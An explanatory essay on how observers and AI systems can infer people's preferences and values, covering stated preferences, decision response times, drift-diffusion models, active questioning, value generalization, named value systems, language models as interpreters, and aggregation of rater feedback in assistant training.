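Suppose 95% of people who prefer salad say so, and only 5% of people who prefer pastries say "salad". Hearing "salad" then multiplies the odds that a person prefers salad by 19, which is more evidence than watching a million of their lunches could provide. But if embarrassment leads 80% of people who prefer pastries to say "salad", the factor is only 1.2.

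The observer can't learn these percentages just by listening to more people, because it would already have to know which of them prefer salad. Mindermann and Armstrong's theorems cover speech as well as actions, so words help only if the observer assumes people are usually sincere and know what they want.

This is still a useful assumption, because it applies to lunches, holidays and careers alike, while a model of impulse buying covers only impulse buying. Words and actions also tend to mislead for different reasons. The smell of pastry tempts the worker at the counter but not the evening before, and the wish to seem healthy affects what they say in an interview more than what they eat alone. If the worker asks for salad and also chooses it when they have time to think, the observer can be more confident that they prefer it. But some errors affect both words and actions. A worker who wrongly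 believes that pastries are healthier will praise them and buy them.

Researchers can look for some distortions in what people say. *Who Likes It More?* (Alos Ferrer and Garagnani, 2025) uses the time people take to answer survey questions to measure bias in their answers and correct for it.

### How long a choice takes

People usually decide faster when one option is clearly better. Alós-Ferrer, Fehr and Netzer (2021), in *Time will tell*, proved that, given this regularity, decision times can reveal preferences that noisy choices alone can't.

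Suppose the pastry appeals to the worker by 1 more than the salad on 80 days out of 100, and the salad appeals by 10 more on the other 20. The worker buys 80 pastries, but on average the salad is worth 1.2 more to them. A Boltzmann learner would infer that the pastry is worth more, because its formula assumes that the daily variation is symmetrical.

Response times would reveal the problem, because the 20 salad choices would be the fastest. Let p be the share of days on which the worker takes the pastry, and let F_pastry(t) and F_salad(t) be the shares of pastry and salad choices that take at most t seconds. The pastry is worth at least as much as the salad on average if

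(1 − p) F_salad(t) ≤ p F_pastry(t) for every t

In other words, whatever time limit the observer sets, the worker must have chosen at least as many pastries as salads within it. To see why this works, let D be the pastry's advantage on a given day. Its average is

E[D] = ∫ [P(D > z) − P(D < −z)] dz, for z from 0 to infinity

If larger differences always lead to faster choices, the choices made within a time limit are those where D is above some threshold z or below −z. When pastries are chosen at least as often as the alternative within every time limit, the expression in brackets is never negative, so the average isn't negative either.

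The test doesn't require the observer to know how much faster people decide as the difference grows. Alós-Ferrer and colleagues show that, if the daily variation is symmetrical, response times can also rank dishes the worker has never chosen between. Suppose the worker picks the pastry over the salad 80% of the time, and over a sandwich equally often. The observer then compares how long the worker took, at most, to make the fastest quarter of the pastry choices in each pairing. If this is three seconds against the salad and two against the sandwich, the salad is closer in value to the pastry, so the worker prefers it to the sandwich.

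The impulsive worker's choices would mislead an observer using this test. The worker grabs a pastry within a second on 75 days, so pastries are ahead at every time limit, and the observer concludes that the worker prefers them. But the worker is fast because they don't compare the dishes, which breaks the assumption about speed. An observer who expected impulses could estimate how often the worker acts on them, because the times separate 75 very fast choices, all pastries, from 25 slower ones, mostly salads. That observer would still have to assume that the slower choices, rather than the fast ones, show what the worker values.

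Observers can infer more if they assume a specific model of how people decide. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, use a drift-diffusion model, in which noisy evidence about two options builds up until it reaches a barrier on one side or the other. If r is the difference in value and a is the distance to each barrier, then

P(choosing the better option) = 1 / (1 + exp(−2ar))

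average time = a tanh(ar) / r

where tanh is a function that rises from 0 and levels off at 1. The first equation is the Boltzmann formula with β = 2a. People who set their barriers further away make fewer mistakes but take longer.

From the lunches alone, the observer could estimate only the product of β and the reward. These two equations allow it to separate them:

| Share of pastries | Average decision time | Reliability (β) | Pastry's advantage |
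|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 1 second | 2.15 | 0.65 |
| 80% | 4 seconds | 4.30 | 0.32 |

The slower worker chooses more carefully and cares less about the difference. However, this calculation assumes that the evidence is equally noisy for everyone. A worker with twice the noise, barriers twice as far away and twice the difference in value would make the same choices in the same times.

Response times help most when someone nearly always makes the same choice. With a = 1, a person whose options differ in value by 3 picks the better one 99.8% of the time, and a person whose options differ by 4 does so 99.97% of the time. A hundred choices would rarely distinguish these two people, but their average response times differ, at 0.33 and 0.25 seconds. When the options are nearly equal, the average time hardly changes with the difference in value. *Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human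 Response Time* (2024) likewise found that response times add little when preferences are weak.

The results with real people are mixed. Sun, Xu and Wei (2026), in *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling*, used data from 42 people who chose between pairs of foods, knowing they would get one food at random from the pair they chose. The researchers trained a small language model to predict new people's choices from examples of their earlier ones. Adding response times raised its accuracy from 63.1% to 70.5% with 16 examples, but only from 58.1% to 60.5% with four.

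Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, found no such benefit when 227 crowdworkers compared answers from language models. The workers also had to rate and justify their choices, which may have hidden any link between time and strength of preference. Agreement among the four people who judged each pair was a better signal, and using it raised accuracy on a separate benchmark by 3 percentage points. Using people's own ratings of how strong their preference was raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which could be due to chance. Using agreement assumes that people disagree because the answers are similar in quality, but they may disagree because they want different things.

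*Time is Knowledge* (2024) argues that what an observer can learn from response times depends on the link they assume between value and time. An observer who knew the link exactly could recover the full distribution of a person's hidden valuations.

### Choosing the next question

A learner can also choose which evidence to collect. Suppose it gives equal probability to two explanations of the 80 pastries: either the worker prefers pastries, or they prefer salad but act on impulse on 75% of days. Both explanations predict an 80% chance of a pastry at the next lunch, so watching it would provide no information. If the learner instead asks for an order the evening before, when no pastry is within reach, the chance of a pastry order is 80% under the first explanation and 20% under the second. The answer provides 0.28 bits of information on average, where one bit would settle which explanation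 is right. But a learner that had never considered impulses would have no reason to ask.

*Asking Smarter Questions* (2026) uses this measure for a robot that shows someone two possible movements and asks which is better. The robot picks the pair whose answer should reduce its uncertainty most, and assumes the person will pay attention to particular features of the movements. If it assumes they will compare how close each movement comes to a laptop, but they pick the faster one, it will draw a false conclusion about how much they care about the laptop.

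Questions also take time and effort to answer. A ranking of several options gives the learner more information than a single choice from the same set, but it may take longer to produce. *Beyond Labels* (2026) therefore proposes choosing the question that provides the most information per unit of effort or time.

If many people's answers train the same system, the learner must also choose whom to ask. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes methods that select the people whose expertise should help most. Selecting people by expertise is reasonable for questions about medicine or programming, but for questions of value, someone must first decide who counts as an expert.

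### Values that people never get to show

No learner can ask about everything a person cares about, and behaviour shows only a small part of it. De Font-Reaulx calls predicting the rest the "value generalization problem". The problem grows as the machine becomes more capable. A program that only picks songs needs to know someone's taste in music, while a more capable machine needs to know how people would feel about every outcome it could cause, including ones that have never happened before.

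De Font-Reaulx's proposal to infer values from other values relies on people wanting many things for the sake of something else. It gives the value of an outcome o as

V(o) = r(o) + Σᵢ Impact(o, xᵢ)

Here r(o) is how much the person values o for its own sake, and each impact is the value that o adds by making another outcome x more or less likely. With some rearranging,

Impact(o, x) = [V(x) − V(not x)] × [P(x | o) − P(x | not o)]

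The probabilities are the person's own beliefs about what would happen if o were brought about or prevented. A correlation isn't enough, because people who get vaccinated may also wash their hands more often.

Suppose Miriam values having flu at −100 and not having it at 0, and believes that a vaccination would cut her risk from 15% to 5%. The vaccination is then worth 10 to her, but it would be worth nothing if she believed she was immune. The learner can also predict that a nasal spray she has never had the chance to use would be worth 5 to her if she believed it cut the risk to 10%.

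It is hard to tell why Miriam wants the vaccination. She might be trying to avoid flu, satisfy her employer or protect a frail relative. Her own explanation would help a great deal, assuming it is sincere.

De Font-Reaulx's conclusion that human values are not irreducibly complex seems too strong. Instrumental relations greatly shorten the list of values a learner has to acquire, but the learner still needs to know what people value for its own sake, and the formula doesn't provide that. The method should work best for outcomes such as large catastrophes, which threaten nearly everything people care about, and less reliably for outcomes where a person's basic values conflict.

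False beliefs cause a further problem. Someone might value smoking only because they think it is harmless. The formula can give the value of smoking under their actual beliefs or under correct ones, and de Font-Reaulx leaves open which value a machine should act on.

### Giving the values names

Designers can also build the reward function from values people already have names for, such as sustainability. *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* does this in two steps. First, experts compare pairs of action sequences and rate how much better one is than the other on a single value, and the learner fits a reward function for that value to the ratings. Then the learner observes a particular person and uses maximum-entropy IRL to estimate how much weight that person gives each value.

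For example, a route through the city might score −1.8 for efficiency and −2.0 for sustainability, while a motorway route scores −2.1 and −1.2. For a driver who gives efficiency twice as much weight as sustainability, the city route totals −5.6 and the motorway −5.4. The driver takes the motorway, even though they care more about efficiency and the city route scores better on it.

One experiment simulated firefighters who weighed professionalism (good and careful practice) against "proximity" (saving as many people as possible, even in dangerous conditions). After training on 10,000 comparisons for each value, the learner ranked pairs of action sequences correctly more than 98% of the time. It then estimated the weight the firefighters gave each value to within about 0.002.

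The second experiment used the simulated road network with 714 road segments. The learner reproduced the drivers' choice of routes exactly but often got their weights wrong. These are three of the ten simulated drivers, with the weights for sustainability, comfort and efficiency in that order:

| True weights | Learned weights | Pairs of routes ranked correctly |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0, 1 | 0.01, 0.01, 0.98 | 99.2% |
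| 0, 0.33, 0.67 | 0.15, 0.41, 0.45 | 95.0% |
| 0.67, 0.33, 0 | 0.54, 0.32, 0.14 | 97.8% |

Fast roads also used less fuel, so different weightings of sustainability and efficiency produced the same routes. The learner already had access to the drivers' complete policies, so more observation wouldn't have helped. The second driver didn't care about sustainability at all, but the learner gave sustainability a weight of 0.15. This error would matter if faster routes stopped using less fuel, for instance because people drove different cars.

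Naming the values makes such errors easier to notice and discuss, but it requires more assumptions. Somebody has to list the relevant values beforehand, and everyone has to mean roughly the same thing by them. The method also assumes that people add up their values with fixed weights and choose mainly on that basis. Both experiments used simulated people who met these conditions. If two real people disagreed about what fairness means, the method could only represent this as a difference in how much they care about fairness.

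### Language models as observers

In novels, letters and online arguments, people often explain what other people want. A language model trained on this writing learns many of the assumptions people make when they interpret each other. If the canteen worker sighs over a pastry, the model is likely to attribute the sigh to regret, and very unlikely to describe the worker as indifferent to food and sighing as part of a routine.

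Mindermann and Armstrong observed that someone could invent a language in which the sensible explanation of a person's behaviour is the shortest one. Training a model on human writing has a similar effect, since it makes ordinary explanations more probable than degenerate ones. In practice, such training can supply many of the normative assumptions that behaviour can't.

But these assumptions come from the people who wrote the text and from the company and raters who trained the model further, and the person being helped may not share them. If Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour differently, a model trained mostly on American writing will tend to explain it as Americans do. The model can also pick up mistakes that nearly everyone makes about other people. The text also includes advertising and propaganda, which contain their own claims about what people want. Somebody has to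 decide which sources to trust, and that choice is another normative assumption.

Relying on a language model's judgement seems reasonable for everyday goals, where people mostly agree about what others want. Two studies from 2026 tested how well language models can infer such goals. *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (Sikes and Sreedharan, 2026) uses 500 planning problems, created for the study, in which a simulated user has several goals but tells the machine only some of them. The user also has false beliefs about the starting situation and makes a plan based on them. The language model receives the plan, the user's beliefs and the real situation, and must list all the user's goals.

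Qwen3.5-27B did best, identifying between 44% and 75% of the hidden goals, depending on the type of problem. It gave a completely correct list for 52% of the problems about planetary rovers but only 12% of those about satellites. None of the models asked the user questions unless told to. Prompting them to ask greatly improved the results for some types of problem, although the answers came from another language model that knew the user's goals. The study used fairly small open-weight models, so it is weak evidence about the best systems available in late 2026.

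In *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, Tack, Laban and Neville (2026) tested larger models on requests that change during a conversation. They spread each standard test problem over up to seven messages, in which a simulated user added details, corrected earlier ones and switched between related tasks. The last message completed the original problem, so they could check the final answer in the usual way.

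| Task | GPT 5.5, one message | GPT 5.5, changing requests | Gemini 3.1 Pro, one message | Gemini 3.1 Pro, changing requests |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics | 99.0% | 80.5% | 98.0% | 82.0% |
| Database queries | 80% | 71% | 75% | 72% |
| Searching for information | 65% | 57% | 51% | 40% |
| Fixing software | 86% | 80% | 86% | 84% |

Both models did worse on all four tasks when the requests changed. The drop in mathematics is striking because they solved nearly all of the same problems when they received each one in a single message. The software results are less certain, since there were only 50 problems and Gemini's results differed by just one. Newer models have replaced both since the study, so current systems may do better.

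In both studies, the researchers decided in advance what the user wanted, so they could test whether a model recovers a definite goal from incomplete or changing information. A model could do this perfectly and still have no good basis for deciding whether the impulsive worker's fast choices or slow ones show what the worker values.

### How assistants get their values in practice

Companies that build AI assistants rely heavily on human feedback. Sun and colleagues point out that the usual method fits one reward function to all the raters' judgements, as if they all wanted the same thing. Suppose 60% of raters strongly prefer short answers and 40% strongly prefer long ones. With β = 1, the fitted reward is 0.41 higher for a short answer than for a long one. This represents a mild preference for short answers, which none of the raters has.

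Developers also write down principles for the assistant to follow. Anthropic uses one such document, *Claude's new constitution* (January 2026), to train its Claude models. It replaces an earlier list of separate principles and mostly explains why Claude should act in certain ways, but keeps firm rules for some especially high-stakes cases. When aims conflict, Claude should generally give priority to not undermining appropriate human oversight, because current models may be mistaken or have flawed values.

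Written principles let the developers state some normative assumptions where other people can criticise them. They are also less brittle than the score in the boat-racing game, because a language model can use its knowledge of people to interpret them. But the assistant still has to infer what the developers meant in cases they didn't foresee, and what the particular user wants. Suppose one principle is to respect people's choices and another is to care about their long-term wellbeing. If the canteen worker has resolved to eat well and asks the assistant to order a pastry, it has to decide whether to mention the resolution, which depends on whether the worker would welcome the reminder.
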